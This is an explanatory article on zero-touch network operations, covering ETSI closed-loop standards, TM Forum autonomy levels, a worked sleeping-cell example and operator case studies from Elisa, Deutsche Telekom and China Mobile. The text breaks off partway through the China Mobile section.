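# Zero-touch network operations: networks that adapt and repair themselves without human intervention, and how safe that is

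## What zero-touch network operation means

Zero-touch network operation means running a communications network with software that monitors it, decides what to change and makes the change without a person approving each action. Telephone and internet companies want it because a modern network contains more equipment and services than people can manage by hand. The central objection, as IEEE's *Autonomous networks* puts it, is that a wrong automated action can spread faster than an operator can step in. Much of the software follows rules and thresholds that engineers wrote in advance. Some of it uses machine learning, and a newer kind uses AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and carry them out with tools.

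### The work that software takes over

A network operator, such as a mobile carrier, runs a network for other people to use. Its engineers configure equipment. A new base station, for example, needs a frequency, a power level and a list of neighbouring stations to which it can pass a moving caller. The engineers monitor the equipment through telemetry, which consists of the measurements, logs and alarms it sends back. They also repair faults and optimise the working network, for instance by tilting an antenna towards a crowded square or switching off spare capacity at night.

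Much of this goes on in a network operations centre (NOC), where staff monitor the operator's network and repair it remotely. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from a telecoms industry association, classes nearly all work that does not require a visit to the equipment as NOC work: analysing faults, predicting them, choosing a remedy, dispatching technicians and making changes remotely. Installing a device or replacing a circuit board is site work. Alarms take up much of the NOC staff's attention. One severed cable can set off alarms on dozens of devices, so staff have to group the alarms into incidents before looking for a cause. They then have to consider cost when choosing a remedy, since a remote restart is far cheaper than sending a technician. Ericsson's *How zero can we touch?* uses this chain of tasks as one of its two worked examples of what a zero-touch system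 could do.

For decades, experts ran networks by following set procedures and using operations support systems, the programs that record faults, settings and performance. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, judge that this worked while networks stayed fairly static. Scripts helped with routine tasks, but a team could only have as many as it could write, check and maintain. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, describe hand-written logic falling behind as services and traffic patterns multiplied.

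The most consequential settings are in the control plane, the part of a network that decides where traffic goes but does not carry it. Routers direct traffic between networks using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which each network announces the addresses it can reach. A separate service, the Domain Name System (DNS), translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers need. If either goes wrong, traffic can stop even when every cable and router is working. Software-defined networking moved control from individual forwarding devices into central programs, so automation can steer a whole network from one place, but a mistake there can also affect the whole network.

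### ETSI's wording

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) set up a group for Zero touch network and Service Management (ZSM) in December 2017. In the founding statement, ETSI (2017) set the goal of having all operational processes and tasks "executed automatically, ideally with 100% automation". These include delivery, deployment, configuration, assurance (checking that a service performs as promised) and optimisation. ETSI's *ISG ZSM Terms of Reference* (2025) repeat the goal almost word for word, and now include AI agents and the evolution "from network automation to network autonomy" among the group's areas of activity.

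That wording describes a target, and ETSI has not really turned it into a definition. The group's glossary, *Terminology for concepts in ZSM* (2023), has entries for self-configuration and self-healing but none for zero-touch, which appears only in brackets as an explanation of "autonomic". The clearest account of what people still do is in *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers* (2021) by Nurit Sprecher, then the group's vice chair, who wrote of networks that manage themselves "without human intervention beyond the initial transmission of intents". An intent is a statement of the outcome people want from the network. Software must translate it into settings, and people no longer approve the individual steps.

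ETSI's design lets people supervise the software, but Sprecher expected the need for supervision to shrink as automation proved itself and trust grew. Whether the software would deserve that trust depends a good deal on what kind of software it is.

### Scripts, closed loops and autonomous systems

Engineers use "automated" and "autonomous" loosely, and three rather different things go by those names. Saving power at base stations makes a convenient illustration.

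A script runs fixed steps. For example, it might switch a station off at one every morning and on again at five. It would switch the station off even if a festival filled the neighbouring field, because the script takes no measurements. Zhang and colleagues call this open-loop automation, meaning predefined execution with no correction from feedback.

In a closed loop, software repeatedly measures the network, analyses the measurements, decides on a change and makes it. Such a loop would switch the station off when traffic fell below a threshold and on again when traffic rose, so the festival would cause no trouble. But its designers chose the measurement, the threshold and the remedy in advance. If the traffic counter broke and stuck at zero, the loop would switch off a busy station and could not detect the mistake.

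An autonomous system chooses how to fulfil a stated intent. If the intent is to use less power without dropping calls, it might lower the transmit power, move callers to a neighbouring station or shut down one of three frequencies, without an engineer having specified which. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy as the capability to achieve goals "by its own means" without human intervention while adapting to changes in the network and its surroundings.

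The same study gives an example of the boundary. A customer reports that video stutters, and the performance indicators show an anomaly on one path. A closed loop can deal with that because its designers foresaw the link between symptom, cause and remedy. If the customer reports stuttering but every indicator looks normal, the loop has nothing to react to. ETSI proposes a second loop above it, which would detect that the lower loop is inadequate, infer possible causes and redesign the lower loop's decisions and actions. At present, engineers do that redesign.

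ETSI describes automation as predictable, and autonomy as adaptive but less predictable. To judge the safety of a script or a closed loop, engineers need to know what it will do when conditions leave the range they designed for. For an autonomous system, they also need to know whether the methods it selects will be acceptable, and they cannot list those methods beforehand. Ericsson's researchers would have an autonomous system consult a person whenever it is unclear how to deal with a situation. That is sensible, but it works only if the software can detect that the situation is unclear, which a loop with a broken traffic counter cannot do.

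Using machine learning does not by itself make a loop autonomous. A loop that forecasts traffic with a trained model is still a closed loop if people set its goal and remedies, although ETSI acknowledges that some engineers would already call it autonomous.

### From autonomic computing to zero touch

The idea predates the telecoms terms for it. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a speech, borrowing the term from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious effort. An IBM manifesto followed that October, warning that computing systems were becoming too complex for skilled people to install, tune and maintain. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), developed the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They described systems that would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves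 to meet high-level objectives set by administrators. Each component would have an "autonomic manager" that monitors it, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out, drawing on stored knowledge. Engineers still use this cycle as the template for closed loops in networks.

Kephart and Chess also expected a gradual handover. Software would at first only collect information for administrators, then suggest actions, and later, as people grew more confident in it, make and carry out lower-level decisions. They wrote that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human error but would also "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make" in specifying goals.

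Mobile operators took up a narrower version. The NGMN Alliance's *NGMN Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (2007) set down a group of operators' common understanding of self-organising functions. 3GPP (2008), the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, then issued a specification that covered the self-establishment of new 4G base stations, automatic management of each station's list of neighbours, self-optimisation and self-healing. Korhonen (2024), in *Self-Organising Networks (SON)*, explains that 3GPP specified the idea only as a concept. It might define the measurements that feed a function, but each manufacturer decided what the function does with them. Not every operator adopted the idea.

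Self-organising functions were limited to the radio network. ETSI's 2017 group wanted automation "end to end", both across the radio, transport and core parts of a network and from the equipment up to the service a customer buys. The group was responding to 5G, particularly network slicing, which lets one physical network carry several virtual ones with different guarantees. ETSI argued that the resulting complexity made automation necessary.

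### Autonomy levels 0 to 5

The industry grades its progress on a scale like the one for self-driving cars. TM Forum published the scale in a white paper, *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019), and has revised it since. The current version divides network work into five tasks and shows, for each level, whether people or software perform them. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* contains the same grid under slightly different names.

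| Level | TM Forum's name | 3GPP's name | Who observes | Who analyses | Who decides | Who acts | Who handles intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Assisted | Assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People |
| 2 | Partial | Preliminary | Both | Both | People | Software | People |
| 3 | Conditional | Intermediate | Software | Both | Both | Software | People |
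| 4 | High | Advanced | Software | Software | Software | Software | Both |
| 5 | Full | Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At Level 0 the software displays monitoring data and people do the rest. At Level 1 it also gathers some of the data and carries out repetitive subtasks that an engineer has set up. At Level 2 it carries out all the actions and does part of the analysis. In the network optimisation example in 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level*, Level 2 software follows human instructions to identify a problem, narrow down its location and look for the root cause, but people still choose the remedy.

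At Level 3, people no longer need to monitor the network, and software shares in the decisions under policies that people wrote. At Level 4, software analyses and decides alone, across several parts of the network at once. People still help handle intent, which means translating what they want into instructions for the control loops and checking whether the network has achieved it. At Level 5, people have no part in that either, in any scenario. The 2019 white paper gave a repair time for each level: weeks at Level 0, then days, hours, minutes and seconds, and at Level 5 "Services never fail". These were aspirations, and the Level 5 claim shouldn't be taken literally.

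Software fully takes over acting at Level 2, observing at Level 3, and analysing and deciding at Level 4. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for safety because people still take part in decisions below Level 4. The division is less clear than the grid suggests, because TM Forum's Level 4 target for fault management still includes manual review of certain faults. The target also calls for automatic repair of whatever software can fix remotely and automatic handling of at least 90% of the types of case. 3GPP adds that a decision a human has reviewed takes precedence over the software's at every level, including Level 5. But this rule does not require anyone to review decisions, so at the upper levels it protects a network only if someone happens to be checking.

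TM Forum says Level 4 requires AI models that learn continuously. 3GPP defines levels only by who performs each task, so an elaborate set of conventional rules could qualify as Level 4. A network's level alone is therefore poor evidence that it uses machine learning.

Assessors usually grade one process in one part of a network, such as fault management in the radio network, rather than the whole network. An operator that announces Level 4 has generally reached it only for individual processes like this, and few operators have done even that. In *Embracing Agentic AI to reach Autonomous Network Level 4*, Crawshaw (2025) put fewer than half of operators above Level 2. In a survey for IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, only 6% of operators ran highly autonomous networks.

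Zhang and colleagues object to using a single ladder. A system may know a lot about the network but have little ability to adapt, and a high degree of automation does not show that it should be trusted to change a live network. They would give separate ratings for how a system decides, how it adapts, what it knows, how much authority it has and how it communicates with people. Separate ratings are more informative but harder to summarize. The ladder is still useful for showing the level at which the system no longer consults a person.

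### Four kinds of unforeseen situation

Each higher level of automation leaves software to handle more situations that nobody planned for, and zero-touch networks are expected to cope with them. ITU-T's *Use cases for autonomous networks* (2022), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, refers to handling "hitherto unseen changes" in a network's circumstances or inputs. That phrase can cover several different kinds of change, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

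Designers build a control loop for the range of values they expect, and an input outside that range can lead to an action that follows the rules but harms the network. Examples include traffic at ten times the previous record, a message longer than the program allows for, and a counter stuck at zero. Engineers can make the software refuse to act on implausible values, but only if they have considered which values are implausible. A stuck counter is hard to catch this way because zero is a normal reading at four in the morning.

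Known faults can combine in new ways. ETSI describes how a mobile service failure may spread when phones repeatedly try to reconnect and the surge of requests overloads other equipment. Operators have a standard response to each part, such as throttling the requests or moving traffic to a standby path. But a standby path that copes well with an ordinary failure may collapse if the whole surge arrives at once. There are too many combinations to test them all. A hundred known faults make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, even without counting the different orders in which they can occur.

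**Controllers can interfere with one another** even when each does its job correctly. In an example from Belter and Głąbowski, one controller raises throughput, which uses more resources, while another takes resources away to save energy, and the service gets worse. Kephart and Chess had already pointed out that programs adapting to one another may never settle and may swing back and forth together. Testing each controller by itself will not reveal these problems.

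**A fault in the automation itself** can disrupt a healthy network when the software that manages it contains a programming error or acts on an out-of-date record or a badly stated goal. Kephart and Chess expected mistakes in goals to be very difficult to trace, because a goal affects the settings only indirectly. Repair is also harder because the management software, which engineers can usually use to fix the problem in the other three cases, has itself failed.

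## How a closed loop adapts: the ETSI zero-touch design

A closed loop's response to an unforeseen situation depends on what it measures, what remedies it has and whether it can hand the problem to someone else. ETSI's zero-touch specifications set out a standard design for all three, but they leave much of it optional, including some of the controls a person would want in an emergency.

### Management domains and the layer above them

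ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Reference Architecture* (2019) divides a network into management domains, each a part of the network with its own management software. Domain boundaries can follow technology, ownership or the way a company organises its business. For example, the radio network could be one domain and the transport network, which carries traffic between sites, could be another. Each domain manages its own equipment and can hide the details from the others.

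An end-to-end domain above these manages services that cross several of them. Suppose a hospital pays for a video link with a guaranteed maximum delay. If the delay grows too long, the end-to-end domain can request a faster path from the transport domain, but it cannot configure a router itself. ETSI separates managing services across domains from controlling equipment within them so that each domain can develop without changing the others.

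The domains find and call one another's services through what ETSI calls an integration fabric. They also share data services, which store measurements and records for every authorised program to use. Programs therefore do not need to keep their own copies, but one wrong entry can cause several loops to make wrong decisions at once.

The ETSI framework excludes the loops that self-organising functions run inside base station equipment, though ETSI acknowledges that these can influence the loops above them. A network may therefore still change its own settings after an engineer has switched off every loop in the framework.

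### The four stages and the shared knowledge

ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021) divides a loop into four stages. The monitoring stage collects data and puts them into a usable form. The analysis stage determines what has happened and, if possible, why. For instance, it might find that a group of links is congested and identify the affected customers. The decision stage chooses the actions, and the execution stage translates them into commands for particular equipment.

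The stages share a store called Knowledge, which holds settings, past measurements, earlier conclusions and actions already taken. Every stage can read from it and write to it, and other loops can use it too. Without such a record, a loop could not detect that it had tried the same remedy ten minutes earlier. This design is essentially Kephart and Chess's autonomic manager, which engineers call MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. ETSI's "decision" stage corresponds to "plan".

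ETSI requires only two of the four stages, monitoring and execution, and recommends at least one between them. This middle part can be a list of rules, a trained model or any other method of choosing an action from data, so the design covers both conventional automation and machine learning.

ETSI requires loops to log their actions ("shall") but only recommends ("should") that they be able to detect an abnormal state in one of their own stages and notify someone. A loop can therefore meet the specification even if it cannot detect that its monitoring has failed.

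### Delegation and escalation

Engineers often nest a fast loop, which makes small corrections, inside a slower one that revises the fast loop's targets. Belter and Głąbowski describe this division in O-RAN, an open design for radio networks, which has one controller for quick adjustments and another for longer-term optimisation. The outer loop has to be slower, or it would react to a network that was still settling after the inner loop's last change.

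ETSI ranks loops by authority instead. A loop is superior to any loop it has permission to control, and loops that merely influence each other are peers. In practice this can produce the same nesting. ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation; Part 3* (2023) proposes that a remote site with little computing power should run a local loop for quick, simple decisions, while a central loop does the heavier analysis. The local loop avoids the delay of sending measurements to the central loop and waiting for commands, and it can keep running if the connection fails.

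A superior loop delegates by giving a subordinate loop a goal and limits on how to pursue it. The subordinate acknowledges the goal, and can negotiate if it can achieve only part of it. If a loop is prevented from achieving its goal and has no remedy of its own, it escalates the problem to its superior, and can list what it has already tried. Under ETSI's 2019 architecture, a loop should try every relevant remedy before it escalates. This rule is questionable when the loop's remedies may be making the problem worse.

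ETSI's *Closed-Loop Automation; Part 2* (2022) uses an earthquake as its example. A loop in one domain detects a surge in traffic, takes a recovery action and reports the change to the end-to-end domain. The end-to-end domain works out which other domain the change will affect and delegates a goal to that domain so it can prepare in time. This works without anyone predicting the earthquake, as long as someone has foreseen traffic surges and provided a remedy for them.

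Escalation has gaps as a safety mechanism. ETSI's Part 1 makes it optional and does not require the receiver, which may be another loop, to acknowledge the report. The 2019 architecture mentions intervention by a human operator only as something a loop "may" request.

### What a person can do to a running loop

ETSI's specifications give an operator's staff several ways to control a loop. A management domain that runs closed loops has to support some of them, at least for internal use.

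| Control | Effect | Must the domain support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | Selects another prepared goal or changes the values in the current one | Yes |
| Set a policy for one loop | Prescribes what the loop does under stated conditions | No |
| Pause the loop | Holds its output between two stages for review | Unclear |
| Disable an action | Stops the loop from taking one particular action | No |
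| Deactivate the loop | Stops it running | Yes |

A policy specifies what a loop should do under a given condition. Policies are optional for individual loops, but the architecture must let the operator's rules limit automated decisions. A goal describes a result and can be expressed as an intent, such as "keep throughput higher than 1 Mbps". Part 1 left the use of intents to govern loops for later work, which ETSI's *Intent-driven Closed Loops* (2024) took up. Staff can change a goal while the loop is running, but only by choosing from a list drawn up beforehand or adjusting the numbers, so even in an emergency they cannot give the loop a goal that its designers did not prepare.

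For a closer check, an engineer can enable a pause point just before execution. The loop then stops there, sends its planned actions to the engineer and waits for the engineer to approve, change or reject them. The pause can also have a time limit, with a setting for whether the loop stops or continues when the limit expires. If the loop is set to continue, failing to respond in time has the same effect as approving the actions.

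It is unclear whether a domain has to offer any of this. ETSI's Part 2 states that loops "shall allow" pause points, but Part 1 puts them in a service that is optional for domains. Part 2 also treats approval as temporary. The operator reviews the loop's actions until it trusts the loop, then disables the pause point. ETSI gives no test for when that trust is justified. Until the pause point is disabled, there is a human in the loop, who must approve each action. Afterwards there is at most a human on the loop, who watches and can step in.

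Pausing a superior loop usually stops its subordinates too, according to ETSI's Part 3, but a subordinate with an independent goal may continue. Part 3 proposes that the pause command specify what the subordinates must do. Without that instruction, an engineer could believe that a whole group of loops had stopped when only the top one had.

Deactivation is the most dependable control, but ETSI's definition of it doesn't include undoing the loop's earlier changes. If the loop has shut down a piece of equipment, someone still has to turn it back on. Part 2 also lets an operator attach triggers, such as a time of day or a traffic level, that start or stop a loop automatically. Anyone who deactivates a loop by hand would need to make sure no trigger will restart it.

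### A worked example: the sleeping cell

In this invented example, two identical radio cells, A and B, cover the same town square and share its traffic equally. Cell A is always on. To save electricity, a closed loop puts cell B to sleep when traffic is light, and A then carries everything. Every five minutes, the loop reads A's load as a percentage of its capacity. If the load is under 30% at three checks in a row, B goes to sleep. If it is over 70% at any check, B wakes, which takes two minutes.

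With a single threshold, the loop would keep switching B off and on even when demand was steady, a problem engineers call flapping. Suppose the loop put B to sleep below 40% load and woke it above 40%, and total demand stayed at 60% of one cell's capacity. With both cells on, each carries 30%, so after three checks B goes to sleep. Cell A then carries the whole 60%, so B wakes at the next check and the cycle repeats. B would go to sleep three times an hour all evening. Each switch forces phones to move between cells, and some calls may drop.

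With thresholds of 30% and 70%, the loop settles. B goes to sleep only when each cell carries less than 30%, which leaves A with less than 60%, too little to wake B. B wakes only when A carries more than 70%, which leaves each cell with more than 35%, too much for B to go back to sleep. In general, putting B to sleep doubles A's load and waking B halves it, so the upper threshold must be at least twice the lower one. Between the two thresholds, B stays awake or asleep, whichever it already was. This dependence on the previous state is called hysteresis.

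At 22:30, while cell B is in sleep mode, an unexpected street party begins to gather in the square. Demand is again expressed as a percentage of one cell's capacity, so the two cells together can serve 200%.

| Time | Demand | Reading from cell A | What the loop does | Demand not served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:30 | 45 | 45% | Nothing | 0 |
| 22:35 | 65 | 65% | Nothing | 0 |
| 22:40 | 110 | 100% | Wakes B | 10 |
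| 22:45 | 180 | 90% | Nothing, as B is already awake | 0 |
| 22:50 | 240 | 100% | Nothing, as it has no other remedy | 40 |

The loop copes with the crowd at first, but by 22:50 it has used its only remedy. The reading cannot rise above 100%, so it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. If the loop's designers included an escalation rule, it applies now, and a superior loop could move some of the traffic to neighbouring cells. Otherwise, the loop will keep checking every five minutes without acting.

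ETSI's Part 3 recommends that a loop record how long each of its actions takes to have an effect, and choose one that can work before users notice the problem. A mobile base station on a lorry would provide plenty of capacity for the party, but it probably wouldn't be ready in time.

A broken sensor produces a very different result. At 19:00 on another evening, both cells are awake and demand is 140, so each is 70% full, but the counter on cell A is stuck at 20%.

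- **19:00 and 19:05:** The loop reads 20% each time and waits for a third low reading.
- **19:10:** It reads 20% again and puts B to sleep.
- **19:15:** Cell A is completely full and 40 of the 140 units of demand go unserved, more than a quarter. The reading is still 20%, so the loop leaves B asleep.
- **Every later check:** The same thing happens, however large the crowd becomes.

Two thresholds are no help here, because both depend on the broken counter.

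However, the data contains a clue, because A's reading stayed at 20% when putting B to sleep should have doubled it to about 40%. A designer who thought of this could make the loop wake B and escalate whenever the reading fails to rise as expected. ETSI's Part 1 describes such a check, which compares traffic before and after an action, but makes it optional.

Part 3 separates an action's efficiency from its impact. In its example, a loop moves phones from an overloaded 4G layer to 5G. The efficiency is the share of the chosen phones that moved. The impact depends on whether the 4G overload ended without overloading 5G. For the sleeping cell, both measures could look excellent if the loop used the stuck counter to measure impact. The loop would need an independent measurement, such as the number of phones that tried and failed to connect.

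### Methods for unfamiliar inputs

The sleeping-cell loop uses **fixed rules**. ETSI calls such loops self-regulating because they keep the same logic however their actions turn out. A rule specifies an action for every number in its range, and designers can add a default for anything else. If the reading is missing or exceeds 100%, the loop could wake B, which would waste some electricity but not cut anyone off. Such a loop is predictable, but a plausible false reading, such as 20%, never triggers the default.

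A forecasting model could wake B before the load rises. It would work well for a crowd that comes every Saturday. If a crowd came unannounced, the model would predict an ordinary evening until the latest readings raised the forecast, and even then it would be extrapolating beyond its past data. Models also become outdated as a network changes. ETSI's Part 2 describes services that detect this and retrain the model automatically. Retraining helps with gradual change, but not with a surge in the next five minutes. If the new training data came from a stuck counter, the retrained model would predict low load on busy evenings.

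Part 3 suggests two ways to detect that a model is unsuited to its input. One compares incoming data with the model's training data. This would probably catch a record crowd, but it could miss a reading stuck at 20% unless it also checked how long the reading had stayed the same.

The other uses the model's confidence score, for instance from a softmax function, which converts the model's raw scores for each category into shares of 100%. The share for category *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all categories, where *z* is the raw score. Raw scores of 4 for "quiet", 1 for "busy" and 0 for "overloaded" give "quiet" about 94%. Because no share is set aside for "unlike the training data", a model can report high confidence about an input it has no sound basis for classifying.

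If either check raises a doubt, the loop can suspend the analysis and request new measurements, or switch to a model trained on more suitable data. In the example, a reading from cell B's counter would have exposed the fault before B entered sleep mode.

**Reinforcement learning** finds by trial and error which actions score highest on a measure the designers choose. It might discover a better sleeping schedule than an engineer would write. In a new situation, though, its estimates are extrapolations, and a common way to improve them is to try actions at random. ETSI's Part 3 warns that random trials may be unsuitable for business-critical networks. It suggests limiting them to a range already known to be safe, or using predefined rules until the loop has enough experience. A stuck counter is especially dangerous here. If the score rewards saved electricity and penalises measured overload,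 putting B to sleep will score well every time, and the loop will learn to do it more often.

**A language model** can use information that no threshold refers to. With access to manuals, incident reports and suitable tools, an AI agent might find a notice of the street party, or instructions for testing a counter that has not changed for an hour. It can then attempt a case for which it has a written description but no past measurements. But the documentation has to be correct and cover the case. Otherwise, the model may produce a fluent procedure with a nonexistent command, and the wording may not show which steps the documentation supports. ETSI's *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026) covers how agents could coordinate tasks and share knowledge. A specification for evaluating them was still a final draft in October 2026, according to ETSI's *Work Item Plan*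 (2026).

**Escalation to a person** brings in someone who can look beyond the network's data, by checking the news or asking a technician to inspect the cell. But people are slow and may also misjudge an unfamiliar fault, so escalation works best when the loop has a safe default while it waits. In this case, it wakes B, makes no further changes and alerts the NOC. In 2023 ETSI had not yet specified anything like this for learning loops. Part 3 only recommended that ETSI define an "escalation or fallback mechanism" for abnormal conditions, such as a lack of accumulated knowledge.

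An unnecessary escalation uses some electricity and a few minutes of an engineer's time. A confident wrong answer can cut off a quarter of the demand in the square, and nobody investigates because the loop reports no problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an undetected mistake does 50 times as much harm as an escalation. The loop should then escalate whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. But if the true chance is 50% and the loop estimates it at 0.1%, it will not escalate.

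Escalating every slight doubt would not work either. A loop that runs every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so 10,000 such loops make 2.88 million. If only 0.1% of those went to a person, the NOC would receive two a minute, day and night, and its staff would probably start approving them unread. The loop's stated confidence has to match how often it is right. This is hardest to establish for unfamiliar inputs, because there are few past cases to check it against.

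## What operators have handed to machines: Elisa, Deutsche Telekom and China Mobile

Elisa in Finland, Deutsche Telekom in Germany and China Mobile report that software now runs parts of their live networks with little or no human approval. They have handed over different kinds of work. Nearly every figure on how well the software performs comes from the operators or from companies that do business with them. These figures are fairly good evidence that software can deal with common faults, but much weaker evidence about rare, large failures.

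### Elisa's empty operations centre

Elisa has the longest record of the three. When Sami Komulainen took charge of its network management in 2008, incidents were increasing, many calls dropped and complaints regularly made the Finnish news. Management was inclined to outsource the work. According to Nokia's *The game changer*, a supplier's profile of Komulainen, his team instead spent 13 months recording traffic and events to compare good days with bad ones. Elisa had its first automated operations centre by 2010 and well-established closed loops about two years later.

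The team concentrated on the radio network, where it expected automatic repair to bring the largest savings and improve customer satisfaction the most. *Two examples of leveraging automation in network operations* (Hill, 2023) describes how engineers listed the most common radio faults, worked out which did the most harm and took the most staff time, and wrote down the steps that fixed each one. Some faults had only one remedy, but others had several that had to be applied in escalating order. The software used a conventional closed loop, in which it applied a remedy and then checked whether performance had recovered.

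By November 2021, software did all of Elisa's alarm monitoring, opened all the tickets that called for action and resolved 90% of those actions by itself. These figures come from Niemelä (2021), *5G end-to-end solutions from operation perspective*, slides by the company's head of mobile access technology. Niemelä also reports 51,000 automated actions a day and a network operations centre with no staff.

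Elisa no longer had anyone in the centre watching alarms and approving routine repairs, but people still did other work. Komulainen said only that "in a way, we have a zero person NOC", and about 100 software developers were building and maintaining the automation. The slides list service operations as work that people still did, and one ticket action in ten needed something other than the automatic remedy.

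Besides restarting equipment, Elisa's automated systems power down base stations overnight, much like the sleeping cell in the earlier example. The overnight shutdowns cut electricity consumption by up to 14%. Elisa vice president Abir Hossain told an industry conference covered by the trade publication TelcoTitans that configuration changes, software updates and rollouts also run autonomously. Before a change reaches the live network, a digital model of the network estimates its effect on customers.

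Engineers usually call such a model a digital twin. Hossain prefers "digital master", because Elisa makes each change in the model first and the physical network then follows it. This lets Elisa try out every change before it reaches the network, but an inaccurate model could miss a mistake, which could then reach any part of the network the model controls.

Elisa's early automations each served one purpose and worked in isolation. By 2016–17 the company had concluded that it could not develop this "spaghetti of automations", as Hossain called it, much further. It moved its data onto a common platform so that software could act across several parts of the network.

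Elisa's best example of an unplanned event is the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, when mobile traffic rose by more than 30% in one night without incident. As in ETSI's earthquake example, nobody had to foresee the cause, because the loops only had to handle more traffic. The network evidently had enough spare capacity.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Elisa has given several figures for the fall in incidents, with different periods and descriptions.

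| Reported fall | Period | What fell | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2011 to 2020 | Incidents that affected customers | Niemelä, of Elisa |
| 71% | After automation began in 2009, with no end year | Incidents | Elisa's software subsidiary, in Hill |
| 83% | Fifteen years, with no start year | Incidents | Hossain, of Elisa, in TelcoTitans |

If the fifteen years ended in 2026, they began in 2011, as Niemelä's chart does, and for every 100 incidents in 2011 there were 27 in 2020 and 17 in 2026. Combining the two figures is risky, though, because Niemelä and Hossain may have counted different incidents. Niemelä said mobile data grew more than forty-fold by 2020, while Hossain said data grew more than twenty-fold over the whole fifteen years. Both can be true if they counted different traffic.

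Elisa measured all of this itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells its automation software to other operators, 110 of them by Nokia's count. There is also no comparison network, and some of the fall would probably have happened without the automation. Over the same years Elisa brought in 4G and 5G equipment, which may have been more reliable than what it replaced, and its measurements began only a few years after a crisis.

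AI also played a smaller part than suggested by the headline *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%* (Tomás, 2026). Elisa used machine learning alongside its rules from about 2012. But if the figures share a baseline, 73 of the 83 percentage points of the reduction came by 2020, before anyone ran a network with language models. Elisa is now building AI agents with Google Cloud. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks* describes what the company hopes they will do but reports no results yet.

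Even allowing generously for all this, Elisa has run a national network for years with nobody in the operations centre while its reported incidents fell. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a person needs to approve each repair in routine operation.

### How Deutsche Telekom's agents handle a crowd

Deutsche Telekom uses the RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google on the Gemini language models, to manage its radio access network (RAN), the part that connects phones to base stations. The system has been in use in Germany since 2025, mainly during large public events. Deutsche Telekom describes it as several specialised agents that work together.

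According to BTW Media, the software searches online directories, social media and other public sources for upcoming events in Germany, and estimates each one's location, type and attendance. From this it predicts where the network may have trouble, then checks for existing problems at the mobile sites that will serve the crowd. During the event it monitors those sites for abnormal behaviour. If it finds any, it chooses a fix, such as adjusting an overloaded site, and starts it without waiting for a person.

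The agent can therefore prepare for a festival in advance, which an ordinary loop can't do, but it depends on sources that anyone can write to. A false announcement could make it prepare for a crowd that never comes, though this would usually do little harm. If a crowd gathers without any announcement, the agent can detect it only through live monitoring.

IoT M2M Council's *Google adds agentic AI to Deutsche Telekom network* describes an agent that checked 611 mobile sites before an event and monitored most of them live. Only five sites, less than 1%, reached peak load, and the agent adjusted them during the event. A bad adjustment would have affected a small area for a short time. The example doesn't show how the five sites would have performed without the adjustments.

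Geelen reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the agent triggered more than 100 remedial actions by itself in its first month, or three or four a day. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) says the agent identified 237,000 events in early 2026, but this counts events noticed, not faults repaired. The company also says that the time needed to manage a major event has dropped from hours to around a minute. At that speed, a person could perhaps stop an action that looked obviously wrong, but could hardly check the reasoning behind it.

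### From the radio network to the whole network

In 2026 Deutsche Telekom began extending RAN Guardian to its subsidiaries in other countries, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia. It also began extending the approach to more of the network with a second system, MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics and Remediation), which combines data from the radio, transport and core networks. TelecomLead's *Deutsche Telekom Showcases AI at Scale at MWC 2026* (2026) reported that the company expected to deploy MINDR more widely in Germany later in the year.

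The wider scope makes diagnosis harder. If a video call breaks up, the cause might be a crowded cell, a failing link between sites or an overloaded server in the core. A fix applied in the wrong place could do nothing or disrupt equipment that was working. MINDR therefore has several agents examine each suspected root cause together, which Deutsche Telekom (2026) says reduces false alarms.

This helps more when the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each of two agents wrongly accepts a false cause 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it only 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, that figure is close to 10%, and the second agent adds almost nothing. Agents that use the same family of language models and the same telemetry could easily make the same mistakes.

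Deutsche Telekom is retaining human approval for critical changes as it moves towards network-wide automation, according to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. So the agents may adjust a busy radio site alone, but a person must approve a critical change. How much protection this gives depends on which changes the company classes as critical. A change that the software rates as minor can still have a large blast radius, meaning that a single mistake would affect much of the network. One example is a change to a setting shared by thousands of sites.

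### China Mobile's Level 4 and the industry's Level 2 to 3

China Mobile makes the boldest claim about autonomy levels. It says that intelligent agents helped its network operations centre reach Level 4, where software analyses and decides without a person. The rating is a self-assessment against TM Forum's scale. IEEE ComSoc's *Bain*, an article about the cost of AI in telecoms, relays the results that China Mobile published through a TM Forum case study:

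- Staffing for back-office operations and maintenance fell by more than 30%.
- Staffing for installation and maintenance in the field fell by more than 5%.
- The average time to repair network faults and resolve customer complaints fell by 30%.

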